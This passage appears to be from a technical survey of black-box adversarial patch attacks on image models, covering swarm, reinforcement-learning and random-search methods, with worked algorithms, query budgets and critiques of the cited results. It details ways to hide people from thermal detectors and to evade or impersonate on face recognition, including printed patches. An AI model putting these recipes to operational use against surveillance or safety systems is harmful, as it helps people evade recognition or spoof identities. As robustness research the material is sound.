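| Patch side, as a share of the person's height | Four patches, random | Four patches, swarm | Seven patches, random | Seven patches, swarm |
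|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 26.2% |
| 8% | 4.8% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 31.9% | 25.7% | 56.9% |
| 12% | 23.9% | 40.4% | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| 14% | 37.2% | 59.3% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| 16% | 38.7% | 59.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |

The swarm clearly beats random placement with four patches of any size tested. With seven large patches it gains almost nothing, because they cover so much of the person that their arrangement hardly matters. The four-patch results may still overstate the swarm's advantage, because it chose from at least 100 candidates, while the random placements seem to have been single attempts. A fairer control would try the same number of random arrangements and keep the best.

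Wei, Wang and colleagues give neither the number of iterations nor the number of queries. One query for each of the 100 particles on each of their 377 test images would take 37,700 queries. Their printed algorithm goes through the images one after another but returns a single best arrangement, so it is unclear whether each image had its own. If the images shared one arrangement, the search could have kept a poor one because it happened to score well on an easy image.

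### The same kind of patch with gradients

Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, solved nearly the same problem with white-box access. To let gradient steps move the patch, they allowed every mask value to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during the optimisation. The method works as follows:

1. Give each pixel on the person a random mask value, and blend in the patch's shade in that proportion.
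2. Compute the detector's highest confidence.
3. Add penalties that favour a small covered area, push the mask values towards 0 or 1, and draw the covered pixels together.
4. Follow the gradient of this total with momentum, smoothing it so that isolated pixels disappear.
5. Stop when the confidence falls below the detection threshold and the area is within its limit.

When the attack used only the confidence, it succeeded on every image but left the covered pixels finely scattered. The penalties for area and intermediate values lowered the success rate only to 99.6%. Grouping the pixels into a proper patch lowered it to 93.6%.

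HOTCOLD's main result is for YOLOv5, but it also reports one for YOLOv3, the detector used in the gradient experiment. The table gives average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy that accounts for both missed people and false alarms.

| | HOTCOLD | Wei, Yu and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3, retrained on FLIR thermal images | YOLOv3, retrained on FLIR thermal images |
| Pattern | Blocks of one shade | Area of one shade |
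| Access | Scores | Weights |
| Freedom | One 3×3 outline, four positions | Any pixels on the person |
| Test images | People more than 120 pixels tall | Images with confident detections |
| Success counted by | Person | Image |
| Average precision before and after | 95.4%, 52.5% | 100%, 12.05% |
| Success rate | 40.1% | 93.6% |

The two attacks used the same detector and image collection, and each used a single shade, but they differed in almost everything else. The gradient attack had more freedom in choosing the outline, and it may have covered a different area, since the paper doesn't give its area limit. The gap of 53.5 percentage points therefore doesn't measure the advantage of gradients over a swarm. Measuring that would require running both optimisers on the same images, with the same grid of cells and the same maximum area.

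The gradient experiment does support HOTCOLD's choice of what to optimise. When Wei, Yu and Huang kept the optimised outline but chose the location at random, success fell to 59.68%. It was 54.16% with the optimised location and a standard outline, such as a square or triangle, and 0% when neither was optimised.

### UPPA: one pattern for everyone

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, use a swarm to find a single pattern of cold blocks that works on many people. Their attack, UPPA, divides the pattern into a 6×6 grid. Each particle contains an on/off value for each cell and a number for how far, and in which direction, each cell edge bulges. If neighbouring cells share their edges, a particle has 36 on/off values and 84 bulges, or 120 numbers in total. If a bulge exceeds the limit that keeps neighbouring edges from crossing, the program sets it to that limit.

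The swarm maximises

F = 1 − (average confidence over all images and random transformations)

The swarm used by Hu and colleagues has 50 particles and runs for ten iterations. Including the starting positions, it tries 550 patterns, but they don't report how many images and views they used for each pattern. With 100 images in five views each, the total would be 275,000 queries.

Against YOLOv3, the pattern reduced the detector's confidence to below 0.5 for 62.42% of the people it had previously found. The rates for other detectors, each with its own optimised pattern, ranged from 20.20% for the transformer-based DETR to 89.91% for Faster R-CNN. HOTCOLD had also done worst on DETR (4.5%) and best on Faster R-CNN (49.4%).

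In the UPPA experiments, Hu and colleagues also tried other optimisers on the same 6×6 description, a control that the older swarm papers lacked. Random search reached 55.41%, a genetic algorithm 54.78% and differential evolution, another evolutionary method, 61.78%. These percentages fit a test on 157 people, with the swarm's pattern hiding 98, differential evolution's 97 and random search's 87. The swarm beat differential evolution by one person and random search by more, but each method has only one reported result, so lucky starting positions could account for some of its lead over random search.

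Ten iterations give a swarm little time to do better than random search. Hu and colleagues keep the inertia ω at 0.9 and both random factors at 0.5. With these settings, if its best positions don't change, a particle swings around them with an amplitude that shrinks by only about 5% per iteration. After ten iterations, the swings are still 59% of their original size, so the particles remain widely scattered. A longer run or a lower inertia might have separated the swarm from random search more clearly.

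Another experiment by Hu and colleagues points to a weak search. They replaced the simple curves along the cell edges with more flexible ones, and success dropped to between 39% and 47%. They attribute this to unstable bends and fragmented blocks. However, the flexible curves can reproduce any of the simple ones exactly, so the best flexible pattern can't be worse than the best simple one unless the limits on the bulges also changed. The swarm more likely failed to find the best flexible pattern. The comparison has another problem, because the percentages for the flexible curves fit a test on 143 people, not 157.

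The size of the pattern mattered more than the optimiser. Using a 7×7 grid and widening the pattern from a quarter to a third of the person's height raised the success rate by 16 percentage points to 78.34%, while replacing random search with the swarm had raised it by seven.

Hu and colleagues also tested how patterns transfer between detectors, but the transfer rates for the pattern optimised on DETR may be inflated. That pattern fooled YOLOv3 72.22% of the time, more often than the pattern optimised on YOLOv3 itself. Its transfer rates fit tests on only about 20 people, and its success rate on DETR is consistent with 20 people out of 99. They appear to have tested transfer only on the people whom the pattern had already hidden from DETR, which would make these rates too high to compare with the others.

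### Swarms that search every pixel

The main evidence that a swarm can handle raw pixels comes from attacks that add faint noise to an image. In Mosli and colleagues' version, each particle is a complete noisy image. A particle's fitness is the drop in the correct class's score minus a penalty for the size of the change. They also altered the update so that the velocity determines only whether each pixel value goes up or down, and the step size is chosen separately.

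With ten particles, their untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of CIFAR-10's small images, using an average of 1,224 queries. With 20 particles, it succeeded against Inception v3 on 82.0% of the much larger ImageNet photographs, using 2,833 queries. Targeted attacks were harder, and on CIFAR-10 they succeeded 72.0% of the time and took 6,512 queries.

On ImageNet, the swarm needed about 135 times fewer queries than ZOO, which used 384,000 per image. The paper reports a saving of about 450 times because it gives ZOO's count as 1.28 million. ZOO's noise was also only about a third as strong as the swarm's. On CIFAR-10, the swarm needed about 10% fewer queries than the 1,360 used by GenAttack, a genetic algorithm. On ImageNet, it needed about a third as many as GenAttack, although Mosli and colleagues had capped GenAttack at 30,000 queries per image.

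They also tested larger swarms. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 63% with 10 particles, 90% with 50 and 96% with 100. The average number of queries rose from 215 to 912 and then to 1,618. The higher success rate roughly justifies the extra queries up to 50 particles, but going from 50 to 100 takes 77% more queries to gain six percentage points.

Mosli and colleagues didn't test patches, which give a swarm far fewer pixels to work with, so these results don't carry over directly.

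The most recent large comparison of optimisers also leaves open how good swarms are, because it didn't include particle swarm optimisation. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) tested seven other methods on whole-image noise. They ranked a genetic algorithm and SHADE, a self-adjusting form of differential evolution, highest because these combined high success rates with weak noise.

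The method most similar to a particle swarm in their test was the Grey Wolf Optimizer, which moves its candidates towards the three best in the group. It did worst when the objective contained no penalty for strong noise. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.2 on the change to each value, it succeeded on 10.4% of images, while the other methods succeeded on 53% to 60%. With a small penalty, its success rate rose to 62.3%, compared with 97.4% for the genetic algorithm. Every success on CIFAR-10 without the penalty came at the first recorded step, so the rates without it reflect the initial guesses more than the search.

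## Reinforcement learning: training an agent to place and fill the patch

Unlike a particle swarm, which moves a group of candidate patches around, an attack based on reinforcement learning keeps a probability for each choice in a patch, such as its position or texture. The program draws patches according to these probabilities, queries the model with them, and raises the probabilities of the choices that worked best. Adjusting probabilities lets the attacker follow a gradient even for a choice such as "texture 12 out of 30", which has no gradient of its own, and without knowing the model's weights.

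In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that makes the choices, an action is a single choice, and the policy is the rule that assigns the probabilities. The environment is the attacked model, which returns scores for each patched image. The attacker turns these scores into a reward, a number that rises as the attack gets closer to its goal. The policy is usually a small neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the average reward.

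Both main patch attacks of this kind train a new agent for every image and discard it afterwards. Training is therefore the search for a patch, so every patch tried during training counts towards the query budget.

### The policy gradient

Let π(a) be the probability that the agent produces patch a, and R(a) the reward for that patch. The average reward is

J = Σ π(a)·R(a)

where the sum covers every patch the agent could produce. The reward for a given patch doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so the gradient with respect to those weights is

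∇J = Σ R(a)·∇π(a)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. However, the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(a) = π(a)·∇ln π(a), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(a)·R(a)·∇ln π(a)

This is an average over patches drawn from the policy, so the attacker can estimate it from N samples:

∇J ≈ (1/N) · Σ Rₙ·∇ln π(aₙ)

The only gradient left is that of the agent's own network, which the attacker can compute exactly. Researchers call this method REINFORCE.

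The estimate is noisy, and subtracting a baseline b from each reward makes it less so. On average, the subtraction changes nothing, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ π(a)·b·∇ln π(a) = b·Σ ∇π(a) = b·∇1 = 0

The mean reward of the samples is a convenient baseline. Each sample then contributes to its own baseline, and this multiplies the estimate by (N − 1)/N on average, which makes it smaller but doesn't change its average direction. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that act on images, gives the same formula for a series of actions, but with an "advantage" in place of Rₙ − b. The advantage measures how much better an action did than expected.

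Suppose an agent places a grey square in one of four positions, each with probability 0.25. The reward is ln(1 − y), where y is the score of the correct class. At position A the square leaves y at 0.9, and at position B it lowers y to 0.5. The rewards are ln 0.1 = −2.30 and ln 0.5 = −0.69, and their mean is −1.50. Subtracting the mean gives about −0.8 for A and +0.8 for B.

If the policy is a softmax over four numbers, one per position, the derivative of ln π(a) is 0.75 for the chosen position's number and −0.25 for each of the others. The table shows the resulting gradients, and the probabilities after one step of size 1 with the baseline.

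| Position | Reward | Gradient without baseline | Gradient with baseline | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.30 | −0.78 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| B | −0.69 | +0.03 | +0.40 | 0.36 |
| C | not tried | +0.37 | 0 | 0.24 |
| D | not tried | +0.37 | 0 | 0.24 |

Without the baseline, both rewards are negative, so the update mostly raises the probability of positions the agent hasn't tried. These errors would cancel out over many samples, but each sample takes a query.

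The logarithm in the reward matters most while the model is still confident. When a patch lowers y from 0.99 to 0.98, 1 − y rises by 0.01, but ln(1 − y) rises by 0.69, as much as when y falls from 0.5 to 0. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, measured this effect with faint noise on small CIFAR-10 images. Their reward compares the logarithms of the correct score and the highest wrong score, so it equals the logit margin with its sign reversed. The attack took 107 queries on average with the logarithms and 579 without them.

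A targeted attack can use ln y' as its reward, where y' is the target class's score. If the service rounds a tiny score to 0, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the attacker should add a small constant to the score first. With label-only access, every failed patch receives the same reward. Subtracting the mean reward then leaves 0, so the agent learns nothing until a patch succeeds.

When the attacker optimises only the patch's colours, the policy gradient adds little to NES. If the policy draws each colour value from a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation σ, a sample δ + σu has ∇ln π = u/σ, and multiplying this by the reward gives the NES estimate without paired samples. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the attacker must also choose among separate options, such as textures or positions.

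### PatchAttack with plain rectangles

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, used policy gradients to attack ImageNet classifiers with score access. Their simpler version, the Monochrome Patch Attack (MPA), covers parts of the image with three plain rectangles of any size. The agent is an LSTM, a network that produces a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier items. It works as follows:

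1. The LSTM gives a probability for each possible row of the first rectangle's corner, and the program draws one.
2. The program feeds this choice back into the LSTM, which gives probabilities for the corner's column, then for the row and column of the opposite corner.
3. The coloured version also chooses a red, a green and a blue value. The grey version skips this step.
4. After completing all three rectangles, the program pastes them into the image and queries the model once.
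5. It computes the reward, subtracts a baseline and updates the LSTM.

The agent makes 12 choices per query in the grey version and 21 in the coloured one. The LSTM's memory lets the second corner depend on the first, which independent probabilities for each number would not allow. The probability of the complete pattern is the product of the choices' probabilities, so ln π is the sum of their logarithms. All the choices share one reward, so if a rectangle is in a good position but has a bad colour, the update makes that position less likely too. The agent needs many samples to separate the two effects.

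The reward also penalises the covered area A:

R = ln(1 − y) − A/σ² (untargeted)

R = ln y' − A/σ² (targeted)

Here σ is the strength of the penalty, not the noise level as in NES. Without the penalty, the agent could cover the whole object.

Coloured rectangles reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0% in the untargeted test while covering an average of 5.4% of the image. In the targeted test, they covered 18.5% but produced the chosen class on only 25.9% of images. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain rectangle removes information but adds none. Hiding a dog's head may be enough to make another class score highest. To make the model classify the image as a lionfish, the patch usually has to contain something the model associates with lionfish, and a block of one colour has no stripes, edges or fine detail inside it.

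### Building a dictionary of textures

Their second version, the Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA), fills the patches with textures made in advance. There are 30 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues made them in four steps:

1. Use Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions most important to a classifier's answer, to mask out the irrelevant parts of each training photograph.
2. Run the rest through the classifier VGG19 and compute Gram matrices from four of its layers.
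3. Sort the Gram matrices for each class into 30 groups with k-means clustering, and take the centre of each group.
4. For each centre, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the picture's Gram matrices match it.

If Fᵢₖ is the strength of feature i at position k in a layer, the entries of that layer's Gram matrix are

Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢₖ·Fⱼₖ

with the sum taken over all positions k. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur. A picture with the same Gram matrices as a leopard has the leopard's spots without its outline.

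Each texture took 10,000 optimisation steps, so the full dictionary of 30,000 textures took 300 million. Building the dictionary requires no queries to the attacked model, and the attacker can reuse it. However, it requires labelled photographs of every target class and white-box access to some classifier. Yang and colleagues used the ImageNet training set, which the models in their test are normally trained on. Someone attacking a service with unfamiliar classes would first have to collect photographs of those classes.

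### Training agents one after another

In TPA, all patches are squares of one fixed size, so the reward needs no area penalty. An agent makes five choices for its patch: the row and column in the image, one of the class's 30 textures, and the row and column at which to cut the patch out of that texture. When the agent's training ends, its patch stays in place. If the attack hasn't succeeded, a new agent learns to add another patch, up to a fixed number of patches.

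With a limit of ten patches, each agent searches over five choices instead of 50. But the program never moves earlier patches, even if they would work better elsewhere once later ones are in place.

The table shows the results on ResNet-50 for 1,000 photographs. The limit was 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. In the last two rows, Metropolis–Hastings sampling replaces the agent. This is a random search that accepts improvements and sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

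| Method | Accuracy left, untargeted | Area | Queries | Target class produced | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPA, grey | 0.0% | 6.6% | 9,659 | – | – | – |
| MPA, coloured | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| TPA, 2% patches | 0.3% | 3.1% | 983 | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| TPA, 4% patches | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| TPA, 10% patches | – | – | – | 100% | 15.4% | 3,747 |
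| Random search, coloured rectangles | 0.2% | 16.9% | 10,000 | 24.8% | 69.6% | 50,000 |
| Random search, 4% textured patches | 1.1% | 5.4% | 3,523 | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |

TPA could use up to eight 2% patches or four 4% patches in the untargeted test, and up to ten of any size in the targeted test. The results on DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNet-V2 were similar. With 4% patches, the targeted attack produced the chosen class on 99.7% to 99.9% of images and took between 8,223 and 8,953 queries.

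The average areas show roughly how many patches TPA needed. If the patches don't overlap, an average area of 10% corresponds to two and a half 4% patches, so each agent took about 3,500 queries. With 10% patches, TPA needed only about one and a half agents per image. Larger patches therefore require fewer queries but cover more of the picture.

In the untargeted test, TPA used 983 queries and MPA used 9,681, partly because they have different stopping rules. TPA adds no more patches once the attack succeeds. MPA is rewarded for reducing the area of its rectangles and stops when the reward levels off, so it can keep shrinking them after the model has started giving a wrong answer. MPA therefore probably needed far fewer than 9,681 queries to cause its first error.

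The averages may also include images that needed no attack. Without a patch, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 72.8%, so it was already wrong on more than a quarter of the photographs. Yang and colleagues don't say whether their query counts include those photographs.

The textures contributed more to the targeted success rate than the agent did. Random search succeeded on 24.8% of images with coloured rectangles and 99.8% with textures, and the agent's rates were about the same. The agent used 40% fewer queries than random search in the targeted test with textures and 68% fewer in the untargeted one. Its coloured rectangles were also much smaller than those random search found.

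Yang and colleagues also made a dictionary of ordinary gradient-optimised patches for the 1,000 classes, again using VGG19. These patches covered 9% of the image and produced the chosen class 98.2% of the time on VGG19, but at most 1.7% of the time on the other four networks. They conclude that the textures transfer better. But the comparison favours the textures, because TPA used thousands of queries to each attacked network to choose among textures and positions. The gradient-optimised patches apparently were not adjusted this way.

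### A hybrid: the agent chooses the settings and the surrogates draw the pattern

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, combined an agent with surrogate models to attack face recognition. They first optimised patches at fixed positions on 1,000 faces. A patch near an eye tended to look like a distorted eye, and one over an eyebrow like an eyebrow. When moved, a finished patch usually worked only close to its original position. They concluded that an attack should choose the position and the pattern together.

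Their patch is 25×30 pixels, or 2,250 colour values, but the agent doesn't choose any of these values. It chooses the patch's position, how much each surrogate counts, and the size of the gradient steps. One round works as follows:

1. A U-Net, a network whose output has the same height and width as its input, turns the photograph into one map per surrogate.
2. The program converts each map into probabilities with a softmax and averages them to get a probability for every position. It sets the probability to 0 wherever the patch would cover the eyes, mouth or another key feature.
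3. It uses the average value of each map to set that surrogate's likely weight, and a further layer of the network to assign probabilities to 20 step sizes from 0.01 to 0.20.
4. It draws five sets of choices. For each set, it runs 150 steps of MI-FGSM on the surrogates to draw a pattern at the chosen position.
5. It queries the hidden model once with each of the five patches and updates the U-Net with the policy gradient.
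6. It stops if the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit of 50.

The limit is therefore 250 queries per image. With three surrogates, each query also requires 450 forward and 450 backward passes on the attacker's own computer.

The reward for avoiding recognition is 1 minus the similarity between the patched face and the correct person. For impersonation, it is the similarity between the patched face and the chosen person. The published update has neither a logarithm nor a baseline. If the five patches in a round receive rewards between 0.40 and 0.45, the update pushes the policy towards all five almost equally. Adding a baseline would therefore be an easy improvement to test.

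The attack worked best on the model FaceNet, preventing correct recognition 96.65% of the time with an average of 11 queries per success. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The first three columns of results are for avoiding recognition. The results in the last two columns come from attacks using three surrogates, or four for the commercial service.

| Attacked model | FaceNet as only surrogate | Best single surrogate | Several surrogates | Several surrogates, impersonation |
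|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | – | 89.4% (14) | 96.7% (11) | 72.8% (27) |
| ArcFace34 | 13.2% (79) | 61.1% (16) | 72.9% (18) | 50.3% (66) |
| ArcFace50 | 16.9% (80) | 60.5% (23) | 72.1% (27) | 49.5% (36) |
| CosFace50 | 11.5% (72) | 33.5% (45) | 62.5% (23) | 40.1% (77) |
| Commercial service | 10.4% (69) | 38.2% (49) | 52.2% (46) | 37.6% (91) |

Good surrogates explain most of the low query count. Eleven queries can't provide much information about how to set 2,250 colour values, so nearly all of that information must come from the surrogates' gradients. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, the same agent succeeded on just 10% to 17% of images and needed 69 to 80 queries per success. Xiao and colleagues had also found FaceNet a poor surrogate. TPA has no surrogate gradients to follow when it attacks an image, and it took roughly a hundred times as many queries when Wei, Guo and colleagues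 ran it on FaceNet.

The agent also has little time to learn. Eleven queries are just over two rounds of five, and in the first round the U-Net still has random weights. On FaceNet, many attacks must have succeeded after one or two updates, or none. Wei, Guo and colleagues didn't test an attack that chooses the position, weights and step size at random instead of learning them. That control might have done nearly as well on FaceNet, though probably less well on the commercial service, where the average of 46 queries allowed about nine rounds.

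These averages leave out failed attacks. If every failure used all 250 queries, the average over all images would be about 19 for FaceNet and 108 for CosFace50. A tester planning a query budget should use these larger figures.

Wei, Guo and colleagues also tested how much each of the agent's choices contributed. When the agent learned only the position, with equal surrogate weights and a step size of 0.1, the average success rate was 69.8%. Learning the weights as well raised the rate considerably, and learning the step size added a smaller improvement. The number of queries stayed about the same. The weights probably matter because the surrogate most similar to the hidden model differs from case to case. For example, ArcFace50 and CosFace50 share a network design, and CosFace50 was the best single surrogate for attacking ArcFace50.

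### Refining the pattern and printing it

Gradient estimation can then start from the finished patch and adjust its colours at a fixed position. Wei, Guo and colleagues used the tanh substitution for this second stage. Nearly black or white pixels respond weakly under that substitution, so the team changed the first stage's loss to allow for this.

| Attack on FaceNet | Avoiding recognition | Impersonation |
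|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation from a random start | 65.8% (1,972 queries) | 50.5% (2,874 queries) |
| Agent and surrogates | 96.7% (11 queries) | 72.8% (27 queries) |
| Agent and surrogates, then gradient estimation | 97.7% (834 queries) | 87.4% (1,311 queries) |

The second stage raised the success rate by 14.5 percentage points for impersonation but by only one point for avoiding recognition, where it also multiplied the average number of queries by 76. A tester should run the second stage only on faces that the first stage fails on. There were few of these when avoiding recognition, so the average would have stayed far lower.

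Printed patches also worked, although Wei, Guo and colleagues started from digital attacks that had already succeeded. To make the patterns less sensitive to small shifts, they repeatedly halved their resolution and enlarged them again during the optimisation. In videos of people facing the camera, FaceNet failed to recognise the wearer in 100% of frames, and the commercial service failed in 33%. When the wearers turned their heads by 45 degrees, FaceNet's failure rate dropped to 36%.

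The method also worked on traffic signs. With YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 as surrogates, a 30×15 patch made the detector NanoDet misread 68.6% of signs, using 36 queries on average. When the attacker chose in advance which wrong sign NanoDet should report, the attack succeeded in 45.6% of cases, using 45 queries on average.

### Learned attacks since 2025

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) still cites PatchAttack and the hybrid by Wei, Guo and colleagues as its examples of placing patches with reinforcement learning. Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 train agents in newer ways, but they add small distortions to images instead of pasting in patches. Their designs could be adapted to patches, although their success rates don't carry over.

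RIBA, an attack by Krone and colleagues, learns more from each query by training a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The program stores every pattern it has tried along with its reward. After each query, it updates the critic 40 times and the policy 120 times, using the critic's predictions instead of new queries. The critic has a single hidden layer of six units. On ImageNet photographs, RIBA optimises a 32×32 pattern and then enlarges it. A patch attacker might similarly use a coarse grid of coloured blocks.

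An agent can also learn from many images and then attack new ones. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. At every step, the agent receives the image and the model's scores, then slightly changes five of the image's 3,072 values. After training on one half of the CIFAR-10 test images, an agent fooled VGG-16 on 64% of that half and 64% of the unseen half.

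Their headline result is a success rate 17 percentage points higher than that of Square Attack, a random-search method, with 31% fewer queries. But the agent that achieved this made changes to the images that were about 40% larger than Square Attack's. On the same test, a set of house-number photographs, an agent limited to changes of the same size succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 48% for Square Attack, and used 255 queries per success instead of 273.

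These counts also leave out the queries used for training. Domico and colleagues updated each agent 1,200 times. If each update used 2,048 queries, a common setting for PPO, training took about 2.5 million queries. The agent saves 18 queries per success, so it would have to succeed on more than 130,000 images to save as many queries as training used, although its higher success rate is also a benefit. Domico and colleagues suggest training on a surrogate instead, which would avoid most of these queries if the learned policy transfers.

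*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) reports far fewer queries for its attack, RLAB, than a cloud service would count. RLAB divides a photograph into squares of 2×2 pixels. At each step, it measures how much distorting each square would change the correct class's score, and the agent decides how many squares to distort and how many to restore. The paper reports an average of 178 queries on ResNet-50 and a success rate of 100%. But a 224×224 image has 12,544 squares, and measuring them one at a time takes a separate image for each. Sarkar and colleagues treat this scan as a small computational burden because a graphics processor can handle the images in parallel, though a cloud service would still count thousands of queries per step.

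Recent black-box attacks that do make patches have often used simpler methods. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) optimises its patches with NES, using as many queries per patch as Fernandez and colleagues reported. The attacked models answer in words, so the attack uses CLIP, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, to compare the meaning of each answer with that of the attacker's target answer. It computes its loss from this comparison, which a reinforcement-learning agent could also use as its reward.

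PatchBandit learns where to put the patch. Each choice of position receives its own reward, so it doesn't need to train a network to make a sequence of choices. In the version without position features, MohajerAnsari and colleagues also replaced Thompson sampling with ε-greedy, a simpler rule that usually repeats the best position so far and occasionally tries a random one. This version succeeded about as often as the full method but took a median of 353 queries on Faster R-CNN, twice as many. On YOLOv5 and YOLOS, the two were within about 6% of each other.

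## Random and evolutionary search: the simpler methods that swarms and agents must beat

Researchers who test a swarm or an agent sometimes run a random search as a control, and it often performs nearly as well, as in Hu and colleagues' thermal-camera test and PatchAttack's targeted test with textured patches. Other researchers have built patch attacks entirely on random or evolutionary search, and a swarm or an agent is worth its extra complexity only if it beats these attacks.

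### Propose, test and keep if better

Random search holds one patch and tries to improve it:

1. Start with any patch δ, query the model with it and compute the loss.
2. Make a random change to get a new patch δ′.
3. Query the model with δ′.
4. Keep δ′ if its loss is lower. Otherwise go back to δ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out.

Step 4 only compares two losses, so the method needs no gradient. It keeps a single patch, so it doesn't have to query a population every round, and it has no policy to train. A bad change wastes only one query. If one change in 20 lowers the loss, 100 queries yield about five improvements, whereas NES with 50 pairs uses 100 queries for one step.

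The search can use any kind of change, as long as the program can generate patches that obey the attacker's limits. Shifting a patch by seven pixels is as easy as recolouring it. But the changes have to suit the problem. Replacing all 1,200 values of a 20×20 patch at random would almost never improve a patch that is already good, and changing a single value has too little effect early in the run. The search can also get stuck at a patch that no single change improves.

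Croce and colleagues give a mathematical reason why guessing can take fewer queries than measuring. They analysed a search that alters scattered values of an image, without confining them to a patch. The model is linear, so each value has a fixed effect on the score. Measuring the effect of all 150,528 values would take roughly that many queries. Random search instead starts with k altered values, swaps one of them for another at each step and keeps the swaps that help. If the attacker is content with any k values among the best m, the expected number of queries is

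(d − k)·k·Σ 1/[(k − i)(m − i)]

where d is the number of values in the image and the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1. With k = 150 and m = 15,000, this comes to about 8,500 queries, or 18 times fewer than measuring everything. The saving comes from accepting good values instead of insisting on the best ones. Real networks aren't linear, so the figure itself doesn't carry over to them.

### Patch-RS: coloured squares that shrink

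Patch-RS, the patch attack by Croce and colleagues, uses score access and makes a new patch for each image:

1. Paint 1,000 squares of random sizes at random places on a black patch. Each colour value is either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta.
2. Paste the patch into the image and compute the loss, which is the margin loss for an untargeted attack and the target's cross-entropy for a targeted one.
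3. In four queries out of five, repaint a random square of the patch in one of the eight colours. In the fifth, leave the colours alone and shift the patch by a random distance.
4. Keep the change if the loss falls, then return to step 3.

Both kinds of change get smaller during the run. On a 224×224 image, the first shifts can be up to 168 pixels in each direction, and this limit falls steadily to 0. The first repainted squares in a 20×20 patch are 12 or 13 pixels wide. The program halves their area after 10, 50, 200 and 500 queries and at longer intervals after that, so it is repainting single pixels by about query 4,000 of 10,000. Halfway through the single-pixel phase, it starts changing only the red, green or blue value of a pixel. Large changes make quick progress at first, and small ones refine a patch that is nearly good enough. Gradient attacks often shrink their steps for the same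 reason.

In the untargeted test on VGG, the median was 429 queries. The squares were still about four pixels wide at that point, so a coarse pattern was enough for half of the images.

Croce and colleagues took the idea of repainting squares from Square Attack, which makes faint noise and starts from vertical stripes. Starting from random squares instead raised the success rate on VGG from 85.6% to 87.1%, and the single-colour changes at the end raised it to 87.8%. On ResNet, the two together raised it from 78.5% to 79.5%, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. How the attack divided its queries between moving and repainting the patch mattered more. Success on VGG was 86.8% to 87.8% when the attack moved the patch in one query out of every two, five or ten, but fell to 76.8% when it moved the patch in nine queries out of ten.

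For targeted attacks with 40×40 patches, only one query in ten moves the patch, because a larger patch has more pixels to set and fewer possible positions in the image.

The same search can make a universal patch. The program adds up the loss over 30 training images, with the patch at a random position in each. It keeps the same images and positions for 10,000 rounds, so that a new patch can't score better just because it was tested on easier images, and then draws new ones to avoid overfitting. The paper's limit of 100,000 queries for this attack counts rounds. Each round submits 30 images, so a cloud service would count 3 million queries.

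Success depended heavily on the target class. Universal patches for "digital clock" worked 97.0% of the time on VGG and 92.5% on ResNet. Patches for "colobus", a monkey, worked 80.1% of the time on VGG and never on ResNet. Testing only one target class could therefore greatly overstate or understate ResNet's vulnerability.

### DevoPatch: shrinking a patch with labels alone

With label-only access, Patch-RS barely searches. Step 4 rejects every change until one happens to succeed, so each query tests only the starting patch with a single change.

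DevoPatch, the label-only attack by Chen and colleagues, begins with a patch that already works. Each candidate is a rectangle described by four whole numbers, the rows and columns of two opposite corners. The rectangle is filled with the same area of a second photograph, so the program never chooses a colour. For a targeted attack, the model must assign that photograph to the target class, while for an untargeted attack a photograph of any other class will do. The search minimises a candidate's fitness value, which is its area if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants and infinity if it doesn't.

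The search uses differential evolution, which takes its steps from the differences between candidates:

1. Draw ten rectangles, each with one corner near the top left of the image and the other near the bottom right. On a 224×224 image, "near" means within about 78 pixels of the edges. Redraw any rectangle that doesn't produce the wanted answer, and after about ten failures use almost the whole second photograph.
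2. Take the smallest rectangle and two others at random. Subtract one of the two from the other, number by number, and add the result to the smallest.
3. Change each of the four numbers by −1, 0 or 1 at random.
4. Query the model. If it still gives the wanted answer and the new rectangle is smaller than the largest of the ten, replace the largest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

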